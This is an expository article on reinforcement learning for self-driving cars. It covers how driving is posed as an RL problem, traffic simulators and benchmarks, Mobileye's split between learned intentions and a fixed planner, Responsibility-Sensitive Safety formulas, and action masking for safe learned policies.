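# Reinforcement learning for autonomous driving: state representation, reward design and safety assurance of learned driving policies

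## How driving is set up as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for their results. In autonomous driving, engineers use it to train a driving policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that maps the vehicle's observations to its next action. Most of the training happens in simulation because a policy crashes often when it has just begun to learn.

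*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Kiran, Sobh and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard layout of a self-driving car. Cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) feed a perception system, which estimates where the road and the other road users are. A planning stage then decides what to do, and a controller turns the decision into steering, throttle and braking. Reinforcement learning is mostly used in the planning stage, though some policies go directly from camera images to steering. The argument for using it there is that each driving decision affects the situation the car faces next. Braking, for example, changes everything the sensors record a second later. Ordinary supervised learning doesn't account for this because it fits labelled examples one at a time.

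### The learning loop

Suppose a car on a slip road has to merge onto a motorway. The car being trained is the host vehicle (most papers call it the ego vehicle), and every other vehicle is a remote vehicle. The simulation advances in steps, say ten a second, and repeats the same loop at each step.

The *state* is everything that determines what can happen next: the position and speed of every vehicle, the shape of the road, and also what each driver means to do. The *observation* is the part of the state that the policy receives, perhaps the distance and closing speed of the vehicles within 100 metres, minus any that a lorry hides. From the observation the policy picks an *action*, here an acceleration and a steering angle. The simulator moves all the vehicles forward by a tenth of a second and issues a *reward*, for instance a small positive number for progress along the road and a large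 negative one for a collision. What the policy learns to maximise is the *return*, the discounted sum of rewards from the present step onwards:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. At ten time steps a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash ten seconds away weighs about 37 per cent as much as a crash now. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it weighs almost nothing, so training would barely reward the host for preparing for a slip road that ends in ten seconds.

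A reward can be very simple. In *Waymax*, a paper on a driving simulator from the robotaxi company Waymo, Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) trained a baseline policy using only a penalty of 1 for a collision and a penalty of 1 for leaving the road. The reward did not include speed, and the resulting policies covered between 163 and 215 per cent of the distance the recorded human driver had covered in the same scene. This is a mild case of a problem that takes more dangerous forms in other published reward functions.

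### The formal models, and where hidden intentions break them

The standard formal description of this loop is the Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $T(s,a,s')$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R$ the reward function. The name comes from the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest expected return.

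No real car's sensors capture the whole state, so the partially observable version adds an observation function that converts the state into what the policy receives. Schmidt, Brosig and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe this function as potentially lossy and classify most traffic problems as partially observable.

A Markov game covers several decision-makers. Each agent $i$ has its own action set $A^i$ and its own reward $R^i$, and the next state depends on all their actions together. An agent's best policy is no longer well defined on its own, because the best way to merge, for example, depends on how the car behind drives. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. A game usually has more than one Nash equilibrium, as Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) point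 out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. In the merge, it can be an equilibrium for the host car to go first and the other car to yield, and so can the reverse. If the two drivers follow different equilibria, they will collide or both stop.

Because other drivers' intentions are hidden, the host's observations do not satisfy the Markov property, although the full state, which includes those intentions, does. Suppose a remote car is 40 metres behind the gap that the host wants. Its driver may be about to ease off and let the host in, or about to close the gap. The next two seconds will be very different in the two cases, but the current observation is the same, so a policy that uses only that observation has to choose one action for both. Many systems use recurrent networks, which accumulate observations over time. This helps somewhat, because a car that has been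 slowing slightly for a second is probably yielding.

A separate difficulty arises when the remote drivers are also learning. They are part of the host's environment, so the transition probabilities $T$ change during training, and Schmidt and colleagues note that the convergence guarantees of single-agent theory no longer hold.

### Simulators and benchmarks

CARLA, Waymax and nuPlan recur in this field. CARLA, an open-source simulator built on the Unreal game engine, renders streets, weather, cameras, lidar and radar, so it is the natural choice for policies that take images as input. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reviews around 100 papers that use it. Waymax renders no sensor data. It takes nine-second snippets from a Waymo dataset with over 250 hours of real driving, uses the first second to set up the scene,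 and simulates the rest with up to 128 moving objects. On one graphics processor, it can advance 16 scenes by a step in about 3 milliseconds. Motional's nuPlan is a benchmark for planners, also built from recorded scenes. It scores each drive out of 100 for collisions, time to collision, progress and comfort. Waymax and nuPlan both test in closed loop, meaning that the planner's actions change what it observes next. An open-loop test only compares a proposed trajectory with the recorded one, so a mistake doesn't affect what the planner observes next.

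### Four ways to model remote vehicles

The simplest option is to replay recorded traffic. Each remote vehicle repeats exactly what a real vehicle did, so the driving is authentically human but does not react to the host. If the host merges two seconds later than the recorded car did, the vehicle behind may hit it. Collision counts in replayed traffic therefore include crashes that an attentive driver would have prevented.

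Rule-based followers do react. The most common is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) devised it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to explain traffic jams on German motorways. It sets a car's acceleration from the car's speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the vehicle in front, and the closing speed $\Delta v$.

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

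The first two terms in the bracket accelerate the car towards its desired speed $v_0$. The last term brakes it when the gap falls below the desired gap $s^*$, which combines a standstill distance $s_0$, a time headway $T$ and an allowance for closing speed. Treiber and colleagues used $v_0$ = 120 km/h, $T$ = 1.6 s, a maximum acceleration $a$ of 0.73 m/s², a comfortable deceleration $b$ of 1.67 m/s² and $\delta$ = 4.

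In the merge, an IDM car travels at 100 km/h and the host pulls in 40 metres ahead of it at 80 km/h. With the values above and $s_0$ at 2 metres, the desired gap is about 116 metres, so the IDM car always brakes immediately at 5.8 m/s², more than three times its comfortable rate. It does not respond until the host is in its lane, because the model covers a single lane and responds only to the vehicle directly ahead. An IDM car therefore never makes room in advance or changes lane to let the host in. It also never misjudges the gap.

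A policy can exploit such traffic. Fu and colleagues trained policies with a deep Q-network, which estimates the return of each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. They trained policies in replayed traffic and in IDM traffic, then tested each policy in both.

| Remote vehicles in training | Collisions, replayed traffic | Collisions, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 8.67% | 4.91% |
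| IDM | 25.15% | 6.50% |

The policy that trained among IDM cars crashed nearly four times as often once the other cars stopped braking for it. Fu and colleagues suggest that it had little incentive to learn to avoid collisions because the IDM cars avoided them. Some of the increase comes from replayed cars that cannot react to anything. The middle column gives a fairer comparison because both policies face the same unresponsive traffic, and the IDM-trained policy still crashes about three times as often as the other. It also did slightly worse in IDM traffic, but that difference deserves less weight because each policy had three training runs.

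Learned imitators are networks that reproduce recorded human driving. They can respond to the host from any direction, roughly as people do, but small prediction errors accumulate over a long simulation until the traffic no longer resembles the data. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with a diffusion model, a network that refines random noise into plausible trajectories. Partly to limit the drift, they used it to drive only the vehicles that interact most with the host, judged by distance, relative speed and heading, and replayed the others. In eight-second tests the host hit another vehicle in 1.45 per cent of cases, against 2.33 per cent among IDM cars, and the distribution of times to collision was much closer to the recorded one. The learned cars left the road in 4.79 per cent of cases, while IDM cars never did. The same measure gives 4.36 per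 cent for the original recordings, so most of these apparent departures are probably due to noise in the maps and labels.

Changing the traffic changed the planners' ranking. On nuPlan's set of hard scenes, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed fell from 75 points among IDM cars to 67 among learned ones, while PlanTF, a planner trained by imitation, rose from 60 to 73. Peng and colleagues conclude that the learned traffic gives a fairer test. Their best evidence is that the human driver's own trajectory, replayed as if it were a planner, scored 69 among IDM cars and 86 among learned ones. The low score among IDM cars indicates a problem with that traffic. But the new benchmark may be biased too, in favor of imitation, since many of its remote vehicles still follow the recording and the others learned from recorded driving, as PlanTF did. The size of PlanTF's real advantage is therefore unclear.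 Still, scores clearly depend on the traffic, as figures in *MDG* (2025), a paper on a generative traffic model, also show. On another nuPlan set, PlanTF scores 84 with non-reactive traffic and 77 with reactive traffic, while PDM-Closed stays at 92 or 93 in both.

The remaining option is to train the remote vehicles by reinforcement learning too. They then react to the host in whatever way their own reward favours, including ways that no recording contains, but nothing makes them drive like people. Vehicles that learn together can settle on an equilibrium that human drivers do not share, such as "the merging car always goes first", and a host trained in that traffic will act as if human drivers follow the same rule. In self-play, copies or earlier versions of the host's policy drive the other cars. Gigaflow does this on a large scale, with one policy driving every car in the simulation.

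### How a policy learns

Imitation learning is the main alternative to reinforcement learning for the host as well. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the network to predict what the human driver did at each recorded moment. It needs no reward function or simulator, but its errors compound. If the cloned policy drifts half a metre from the lane centre, the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, because careful drivers are rarely in that position. The next prediction is therefore worse, and the car drifts further. Reinforcement learning lets the policy make its own mistakes and learn from the consequences, but it depends on the reward and on the simulated traffic. It does not automatically perform better. In Waymax, with IDM cars in the test, the best cloned policy collided in 4.59 per cent of runs and left the road in 1.11 per cent, while the reinforcement-learning policies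 collided in 4.91 to 6.50 per cent and left the road in about 4 per cent. Fu and colleagues kept all their baselines simple and expected large improvements, so these results do not establish which approach is better.

Most current driving policies that learn from reward use some form of policy gradient. The method runs the policy, records the outcomes, and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ so that actions which turned out better than expected become more probable. "Better than expected" is the advantage $\hat A_t$, the difference between the return that followed an action and the return that a second network had forecast. Simulated driving costs computing time, so engineers want several updates from each batch of experience, and with the plain method this often changes the policy so much that it ruins it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017)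 introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limits the change. It takes the ratio $\rho_t$ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. If the old policy accelerated into the gap with probability 0.10 and this went well, the objective rewards an increase to 0.12 and nothing beyond. The minimum keeps the full penalty in force when a change makes matters worse. On seven simulated robot tasks, with a random policy at 0 and the best result at 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the unclipped one −0.39.

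The forecasting network, or critic, is needed only during training, so multi-agent methods can give it information that the policy lacks. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the critic receives every vehicle's observations and actions, and often privileged state, which is exact simulator information that a real car would have to estimate. The policy receives only what its own vehicle could sense. After training, engineers discard the critic and each vehicle drives on its own. A single policy controlling every car would be impractical because the number of joint actions grows too quickly: ten cars with five possible actions each have almost ten million. Letting each car learn independently avoids this growth, but Schmidt and colleagues report that it usually performs worse than cooperative training, although it does as well or better in some environments.

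Anyone who trains a driving policy with these tools has to decide how to model the other drivers, what the policy should observe and be rewarded for, and what would show that it is safe enough to control a car. A collision rate from simulation is not enough to show this by itself, because the same Waymax policy crashed in 6.5 or 25 per cent of runs depending on what controlled the other cars.

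## Mobileye's 2016 proposal: learn the intentions, fix the safety rules

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argued that penalising crashes during training stops working as a way to prevent them when accidents are as rare as they must be on real roads. The three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, and they proposed keeping safety out of the learning altogether. In their design, a neural network learns what the host vehicle should try to do, such as move one lane over and let the car behind go first. A conventional planning program with no learned parts then computes the path, discarding any that comes too close to another car.

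### A gradient that needs no model of other drivers

Because other drivers' intentions are hidden, the host vehicle's observations lack the Markov property. This most affects methods such as deep Q-networks, which learn a single value for each observation and action, although the right value depends on what the other driver intends to do. Earlier in 2016, *Long-term Planning by Short-term Prediction*, by Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Ben-Zrihem and colleagues, had called value-based methods problematic for driving on these grounds.

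The later paper uses a policy gradient instead. Take one simulated merge that lasts $T$ steps. At step $t$ the policy observes $o_t$ and picks action $a_t$, and the merge as a whole earns a return $R$. The estimator is

$$\hat\nabla = R\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Each term in the sum is the change to the network's parameters $\theta$ that would make action $a_t$ more probable. All of a merge's actions therefore become more probable if its return is high and less probable if its return is negative. The estimator's average over many merges equals the gradient of the expected return.

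The proof starts from the probability of one particular merge:

$$P_\theta = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr[o_t \mid h_t]\;\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the entire history before step $t$, so the host's next observation can depend on anything that has happened so far, such as a driver easing off three seconds ago. In a Markov model, it would depend only on the latest observation and action. Because $\nabla P_\theta = P_\theta \nabla \log P_\theta$, the gradient of the expected return is the average of $R\,\nabla\log P_\theta$. The logarithm turns the product into two sums, one over the terms $\log\Pr[o_t \mid h_t]$ and one over the terms $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$. The first sum does not contain $\theta$, since the network influences other drivers only through the host's actions, which are already in the history. Its gradient is therefore zero, and the remaining term is the estimator,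 which requires no model of how the other drivers behave.

This result gives the correct gradient for a policy that acts on the current observation, but such a policy must treat a driver who will yield and one who won't the same way when the observation doesn't distinguish them. The result also requires the other drivers' behaviour to stay the same when $\theta$ changes, which is false if copies of the host's current network drive the other cars.

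The estimate can also be correct on average but very noisy. The usual remedy, as with the advantage in PPO, is to subtract a baseline from $R$. This baseline is a forecast of the return that ignores the chosen action. Without the Markov property, the ideal forecast depends on the whole history and is harder to learn, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues fitted a simpler baseline by linear regression.

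### Why a large crash penalty fails

Suppose a merge that ends in a crash gives a return of $-r$, and any other merge gives a return between −1 and 1, depending on how smooth and successful it was. If the policy crashes with probability $p$, crashes lower the expected return by $pr$. The penalty $r$ must be large enough that this loss outweighs whatever the policy gains by driving recklessly.

Say a reckless policy forces its way into more gaps than a careful one and so gains 0.1 in average return, at the cost of one crash in a million merges. Training will favour the careful policy only if $0.000001 \times r$ exceeds 0.1, so $r$ must exceed 100,000. The trouble is what this does to the variance of the return. The average of $R^2$ is at least $pr^2$ because of the crashes alone, and the mean of $R$ lies no further from zero than $pr + (1-p)$. Therefore

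$$\operatorname{Var}[R] \;\ge\; pr^2 - \big(pr + (1-p)\big)^2 \;\approx\; pr^2$$

where the approximation holds for large $r$. The paper states this as Lemma 3. In the example, the variance is about 10,000, whereas the variance of accident-free driving is at most 1 because all its returns lie between −1 and 1. For the same gain of 0.1, rarer accidents make matters worse:

| Accident probability per merge | Smallest sufficient penalty | Approximate variance | Merges per accident, on average |
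|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 million | 10 million | 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion row uses the accident probability that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind.

In the one-in-a-million case, if the learner updates after every 10,000 merges, about 99 batches in 100 contain no crash, and in those the reckless policy has an average return 0.1 higher. In the remaining batch, a single crash lowers the average return by 10, a hundred times the gain, and the estimator makes every action in the fatal merge less probable, including the sensible ones. Only an average over millions of merges gives the correct answer. A baseline doesn't solve the problem, because it has to be estimated from the same data and is just as unstable.

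Another limit is that changing the penalty for an accident cannot reduce the number of merges needed to observe one. An accident with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ merges to occur on average, so the paper concludes that any algorithm that minimises expected cost needs at least that many. Even then, it may have no accident to learn from. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proved in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that $1/p$ independent samples have at least a 13 per cent chance of containing no accident. This result also bears on how many miles of test driving could prove a car safe.

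*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) also derives a large variance in the policy gradient from the rarity of safety-critical events. But the bound of $1/p$ applies to plain sampling, in which dangerous situations come up as often as they would on the road. A simulator can produce them more often and correct for this by giving each one less weight. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) uses this technique, called importance sampling, to estimate failure rates. The argument is therefore strong against adding a huge crash penalty to ordinary simulated traffic, but weaker against learning about crashes in general.

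Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who co-wrote the 2016 proposal, have since argued that the problem is worse for imitation. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), they derive that the number of training examples needed to learn a rare case with probability $p$ grows as $1/(d\,p^2)$, where $d$ is the dimension of the input. Over $T$ training steps, the useful signal from the rare case grows in proportion to $pT$, while the common cases add noise that grows as $\sqrt{T/d}$, because a driver in an ordinary scene could have made several correct choices and the recording contains only one. With $p$ at one in a million and $d$ at 1,000, the formula gives about a billion examples, a thousand times $1/p$. The derivation uses a synthetic task and a network with one hidden layer, and it appears in an opinion piece on the website of a company that sells an alternative to pure imitation.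 It explains a mechanism but does not measure how much data a real driving system needs.

### Desires and the trajectory planner

The 2016 proposal splits the policy into a learned part, which maps the observation to a set of "Desires", and an unlearned part, which turns the Desires into a trajectory and rejects unsafe ones. If the planner never executes a trajectory that ends in a crash, the crash penalty $-r$ drops out of the return, which then stays between −1 and 1, and training can focus on comfort and strategy.

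A Desire consists of a target speed, a lateral position and a label for each remote vehicle. The lateral position runs from 1 to 4 in half-lane steps, where whole numbers are lane centres and halves are the markings between lanes. The labels are "give way", "take way" (go first) and "offset" (keep clear of the vehicle's path). They fix the order in which the host and the remote vehicles pass, and the planner chooses the exact steering and braking.

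The planner considers trajectories of ten points, spaced 0.1 seconds apart, and compares them with a predicted trajectory for every remote vehicle. Let $i$ be the first step at which the host's path comes close to a remote vehicle's predicted path, and $j$ the step at which the remote vehicle reaches the same place. With $\tau$ = 0.1 s, and with square brackets and a plus sign meaning that a negative value counts as zero, the costs are:

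| Part of the Desire | Cost of a trajectory |
|---|---|
| Target speed | Squared difference between target and actual speed, summed over the steps |
| Lateral position | Distance from the desired position, summed over the points |
| Give way | $[\tau(j-i)+0.5]_+$ |
| Take way | $[\tau(i-j)+0.5]_+$ |
| Offset | A penalty on closeness between the two trajectories |

The 0.5 in the give-way cost means that the host is penalized unless it arrives at least half a second after the other car. If the other car is expected to reach the crossing point after 0.3 seconds and the host after 0.6, the cost is 0.2. It falls to zero if the host arrives at 0.8 seconds or later. The take-way cost penalizes the host unless it arrives at least half a second before the other car.

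The planner takes a weighted sum of these costs, and can add another for jerky driving. It then picks the trajectory with the lowest total that satisfies the hard constraints. In the paper's two examples of hard constraints, the host may not leave the roadway, and its position at step $i$ may not be close to a remote vehicle's predicted position at step $j$ when $i$ and $j$ are nearly equal. Two cars may therefore use the same patch of road, but not at nearly the same time. The half-second gap is a cost, not a hard constraint, so the planner can shorten it when speed or lane position matters more.

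An early reaction came from a blog on autonomous vehicle testing, Foretellix's *Misc stuff* (2017). The blogger preferred this arrangement to the other ways he knew of combining reinforcement learning with safety, because the policy can produce riskier Desires if the planner stops the few that turn out to be dangerous. He doubted, though, that it would solve every safety issue.

### The double merge and the option graph

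The paper's running example is a double merge, in which two roads join and separate again shortly afterwards. Some cars have to cross to the other side before the roads separate. In dense traffic, the cars' trajectories have too many possible combinations to list, and a car that only waits for a clear gap may end up on the wrong road.

Even the set of Desires is large. The labels can be assigned to ten remote vehicles in 59,049 ways, and there are seven lateral positions, which makes about 413,000 combinations before counting speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore arranged the choice as an option graph, a branching sequence of small decisions with a separate neural network for each kind of decision.

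Suppose the host is in lane 2 and its route continues from lane 3, where car A is slightly ahead and car B is slightly behind. The policy works through the graph as follows:

1. It decides whether the host is already in the merging area or still preparing for it.
2. It decides whether to change lane or stay, and here it chooses lane 3.
3. It picks "go", "push" or "stay". "Go" sets the lateral position to 3, "stay" leaves it at 2, and "push" sets it to 2.5, so that the host drives on the lane marking and makes its intention obvious. Car B has left only a small gap, so the policy picks "push".
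4. It chooses to accelerate, decelerate or keep the same speed.
5. It goes through the remote vehicles one at a time and labels each. Car A gets "give way" and car B gets "take way". One network does all the labelling, so the number of cars can vary.

The planner now searches for a trajectory that takes the host to the lane marking behind A and ahead of B. If B speeds up and closes the gap, the hard constraints should rule out trajectories that cut in front of it, and the policy can switch to "stay" at its next decision. An engineer who reviews the drive can see what maneuver the policy chose, which is difficult with a network that outputs only steering and acceleration.

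The graph also reduces the noise from long episodes. The host starts preparing 300 metres before a 100-metre merging area and travels at 16 metres per second, or about 60 km/h. The manoeuvre therefore takes 25 seconds, or 250 steps at ten decisions a second. The estimator adds up a term for each step and multiplies the sum by the return of the whole merge, so a bad choice at second 20 lowers the credit assigned to a good choice at second 3.

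The policy can learn decisions low in the graph from much shorter episodes. Once it has chosen "change lane" and "go", two or three seconds are enough to judge whether it labelled the other cars well, so it can learn the labels from episodes of 20 to 30 steps with a separate reward. High-level decisions need the full 25 seconds, but the policy can make them less often. If it reconsiders its lane choice once a second instead of ten times, the merge contains about 25 such decisions. In both cases, the effective horizon shrinks by a factor of about ten.

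The drawback is that someone has to write the short-term rewards. A label that looks right after three seconds, such as giving way to a whole queue of cars, can still leave the host car on the wrong road at the end. The paper specifies that the overall reward should account for a successful merge, a smooth trajectory and the comfort of the other vehicles, but it gives no formula for this reward or for the short-term ones, so nobody can check whether they agree.

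### Imitation first, then two alternating groups

The researchers first trained the policy to imitate human drivers, which let it skip the long early phase of random driving. Recordings contain the path a driver took but not the decisions behind it. Some of those decisions can be reconstructed from the path. If the human ended up behind a car whose path crossed theirs, the researchers labeled the decision "give way". They treated other decisions, such as "push" versus "go", as hidden variables. The option graph assigns a probability to every possible trajectory, and they trained the networks to maximize the probability of the trajectory the human chose.

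They then improved the policy by policy gradient in a simulator they had also initialised by imitation. Each car received the lane geometry, the free space around it, and the position, velocity and heading of every car within 100 metres. When it was 300 metres from the merging area, it also received the side it had to end up on.

For this stage they used a form of self-play. They divided the cars into groups A and B. Group A drove with a fixed policy while group B learned. When B's learning converged, the groups swapped roles, and this continued for ten rounds.

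The alternation fits the condition in the gradient proof because, while group A's policy is fixed, its reactions to the host do not depend on the parameters being trained. The learners in group B therefore face stable opponents. Cars in B may still meet one another as they learn, so the alternation reduces the difficulty but may not remove it.

As in other self-play, nothing in the training keeps the driving humanlike. Both groups start with roughly human habits learned by imitation, but over ten rounds they adapt only to each other. B may learn, for example, that "push" always works. Testing against people or simulated drivers from outside the two groups would reveal such a habit, but the paper reports no such test.

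*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, presented as a talk at a 2016 workshop of the NIPS machine-learning conference, reports no success or collision rates, only videos. The sensing, simulation and planning software and the human driving data all belonged to Mobileye, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the work as "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment". They left a comparison with other methods to future work, so whether the architecture merges better than a simpler one remained open. The paper's lasting contributions are therefore the variance argument and the architecture, neither of which depends on the videos.

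### How far the guarantee reaches

The planner can ensure only that the chosen trajectory stays clear of the predicted trajectories of the vehicles it knows about, for as long as the chosen trajectory lasts. This is weaker than the paper's claim that the split makes it possible to "always ensure functional safety".

The trajectories in the experiment last one second. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, had used the physics of braking to show why a short look-ahead is dangerous. A vehicle with speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a$ needs time $v/a$ and distance $v^2/2a$ to stop. At the double merge's speed of 16 m/s, with braking of 6 m/s², the host needs 2.7 seconds and 21 metres to stop, but a one-second trajectory at constant speed covers only 16 metres. A stationary car 18 metres ahead is therefore beyond the end of the trajectory and violates no constraint, although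 the host can no longer stop in time. Braking at 8 m/s² shortens the stopping distance to 16 metres, which leaves no margin. At a motorway speed of 30 m/s, even that braking takes 56 metres, while the trajectory covers only 30.

The learned policy would probably slow down earlier, since the human drivers it imitated did. But safety would then depend on the learned policy, which the split between learned intentions and fixed safety rules was meant to avoid. The constraints in the paper are examples, and a production planner could add one for stopping distance. Fraichard notes that for stationary obstacles, it is enough to look ahead for as long as the car takes to stop.

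Moving cars are harder to plan around, because planning further ahead requires predicting further ahead. If the planner predicts that car B will hold its speed and B instead accelerates at 2 m/s², the prediction is wrong by 1 metre after one second and by 9 metres after three. A one-second trajectory therefore relies on good predictions but may end where a crash is unavoidable, while a three-second trajectory leaves time to stop but can be wrong by two car lengths. To be certain of avoiding a crash, the planner would have to allow for everything B might do, and in dense traffic it would then hardly ever merge. The policy-gradient proof kept the difficulty of hidden intentions out of the learning, but the planner still faces it when predicting what other cars will do. The paper does not specify how the planner makes those predictions.

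The constraints also depend on sensing. A car that the sensors miss has no predicted trajectory, so no constraint applies to it. And a car with others close on all sides cannot prevent one of them from swerving into it. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accepted in their 2017 paper that absolute safety is impossible. They replaced the goal of never crashing with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules under which the self-driving car never *causes* a crash.

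The split also changes the policy's incentives. If crashes never enter its return, the policy gains no reward by staying away from the limits of the constraints, and it may learn to choose the tightest gap the planner allows. Errors in the planner's predictions then matter more often than they would with a cautious policy. Restoring a crash penalty for these remaining failures would bring back the variance problem, because they should be rare. An engineer would have to measure the planner's failure rate with the trained policy in control, since a rate measured with a more cautious policy could be far too low.

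Even within Mobileye, how to measure safety was in dispute. According to Foretellix, Shashua said after a talk that the double merge could be validated only in simulation, with a generative model of human drivers that included reckless ones, and not on a test track. Later in 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that validating such a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy. For example, a simulator might correctly predict the accident rate of one policy, but a new policy might, once in a hundred million cases, do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model that reaction, since the old policy never provoked it, so its accuracy for the old policy is no evidence that it will be accurate for the new one.

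Mobileye has kept the basic division. In January 2026, Shashua told investors about a system trained in simulation by multi-agent reinforcement learning, which Mobileye describes as self-play. Schwiger (2026) reported in *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that a fast layer handles immediate safety, while a slower one interprets the scene and adjusts the driving policy.

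## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and other checks on a learned policy's actions

In their 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replaced the 2016 planner's predictions about other cars with assumptions about the worst that another driver may reasonably do. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into formulas. A driver must not run into the car ahead, cut in recklessly, take a right of way that others have not given, or drive carelessly where the view is blocked. The driver must also avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another. RSS does not depend on how the car chooses its actions, so it can check a neural network as well as a conventional program.

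### The safe distance and the proper response

Consider two cars in one lane. The gap between them is safe if the rear car can avoid a collision even when the front car brakes hard and the rear car accelerates until it reacts. This requires a gap of at least

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

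- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the least it must brake afterwards.
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest braking it assumes of the front car.
- The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

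Let both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s and a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more and the front car at 8 m/s² or less, the safe gap is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If the rear car instead commits to braking at 8 m/s², the third term halves and the gap shrinks to about 14 metres. The safety proof holds in both cases, but a car that keeps 14 metres has to make an emergency stop whenever the gap becomes unsafe, which it may not manage on a wet road. For comparison, the 1.6-second headway of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) comes to 32 metres at this speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters, because they determine what every driver may assume about the others.

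A situation becomes *dangerous* when the gap falls below the safe distance. Under the *proper response*, the rear car may do anything during its response time except exceed the maximum acceleration. It must then brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the situation is still dangerous.

The proof that this prevents rear-end crashes uses induction. Two cars cannot collide unless the gap between them first becomes unsafe. At that moment, the gap is still just long enough for the worst case, by the definition of $d_{\min}$. A rear car that responds properly either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision, and it drives on only from a safe gap. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again. The full model extends this to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden areas. If every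 driver follows the model and its assumptions hold, nobody crashes. If another driver violates it, a car that responds properly may still be hit, but it has not caused the crash.

Because of the induction, the check needs only current positions and speeds. With the cautious braking value above, a host at 16 m/s is in a dangerous situation 47 metres from a stationary car, whereas the 2016 planner's constraints allowed a gap of 18 metres. The check also takes little compute, since the host works out a limit on its acceleration for each remote vehicle separately and obeys the strictest. These limits can't contradict each other, because RSS never obliges a car to speed up for a vehicle approaching from behind.

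### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found 47 papers that combine such a check with a learned policy and grouped them by what happens to an unsafe action. All the methods need a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$ that equals 1 if the check can verify that action $a$ is safe in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The function may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. These checks run while the car drives, unlike offline verification, which examines the trained network beforehand.

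*Masking* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. The probabilities of the remaining actions are scaled up so that they again sum to 1:

$$\pi_m(a\mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}$$

Suppose the policy would accelerate with probability 0.5, hold its speed with probability 0.2 and brake with probability 0.3, but the gap is too short to accelerate safely. After masking, it holds its speed with probability 0.4 and brakes with probability 0.6. Masking is simple with a short list of actions and harder with continuous steering and acceleration. It also requires a fallback for states in which no action passes the safety check. In such states, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) has the car execute the action with the highest estimated probability of reaching the goal safely.

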